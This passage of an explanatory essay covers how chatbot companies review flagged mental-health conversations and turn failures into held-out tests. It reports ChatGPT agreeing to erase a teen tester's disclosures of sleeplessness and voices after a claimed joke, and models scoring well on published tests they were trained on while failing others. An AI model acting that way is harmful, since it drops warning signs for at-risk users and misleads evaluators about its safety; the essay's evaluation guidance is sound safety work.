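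Live review can also protect the person in the conversation, but only if someone acts quickly. In 2025 OpenAI said it sent conversations about plans to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts, as Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. The team could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, because it wanted to respect users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

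There are good reasons for treating self-harm differently. An unexpected police visit can frighten a suicidal person, and people may stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. But this policy leaves a suicidal adult dependent on the chatbot's reply and any crisis line it offers. Teenagers with linked accounts also have the parental alert. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour.

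Reviewers prevent some false alarms, but they can only review so many conversations. Stamatis and colleagues reached that limit with a sample of only 10,000 conversations. In September they sent clinicians every conversation that the grader had flagged at least once in four readings and Ash's classifier had missed. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep handling, so in December the researchers required at least three flags. The stricter rule probably missed few failures, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags turned out to be a failure.

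A small shortage of reviewers can lead to long waits. If a team can review 1,000 flags a day and receives 1,050, 5,000 flags will be waiting after 100 days. A new flag would then wait about five days if reviewers took them in order. That delay is acceptable if the company only wants to estimate a failure rate, but it makes a parental alert almost useless. The company should keep urgent cases in a separate queue, monitor how long they wait and have extra staff available for busy nights.

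### Turning a live failure into a new test

When reviewers find a dangerous reply, the quickest fix is to train the model on that conversation, but the model may learn to handle only that wording, as in the retests of early GPT-4.

One of Common Sense Media's conversations shows how to do better. A tester using a 13-year-old's account described three days without sleep, voices and secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT did recommend speaking to an adult, but it also agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory. A developer could turn this into a test as follows:

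1. Clinicians describe the general fault, which here is that the model lets a user's retraction cancel an earlier warning sign.
2. Testers write about 200 new conversations with different users, symptoms and kinds of retraction. If the failure came from a real user, they do not copy the person's words. They include some obvious jokes, so that a model that treats every joke as an emergency also fails.
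3. The team runs the released model on the new conversations. If it rarely fails, the tests have not captured the fault.
4. Before any training, a separate team locks away half of the conversations. It divides them by situation, for example by giving the engineers those about psychosis and keeping those about eating disorders. A random split would put near-copies in both halves.
5. The engineers train the model, and the separate team tests it on both halves.

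Suppose the model fails 60% of the conversations in each half before training. If it fails 5% of the engineers' half and 45% of the locked half after training, it has mostly learned the examples in the engineers' half. If it fails only 10% of the locked half, it has probably learned something more general.

Published tests are especially easy to train for, deliberately or by accident, because anyone can include them in training data. The results of Stamatis and colleagues show that a near-perfect score on a published test may mean little. GPT-5.1 responded appropriately to nearly all the plainly unsafe requests in SimpleSafetyTests but gave harmful replies to 52% of the prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

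Locked tests also become less reliable over time, because engineers learn a little about the hidden conversations each time they see a score and adjust the model. The separate team should regularly replace some of these tests with ones based on newer failures. The developer should also look for the same fault in the next sample of live conversations. If the model passes the locked tests but real users still receive the same bad replies, the clinicians need to reread those users' conversations and find what the tests missed.
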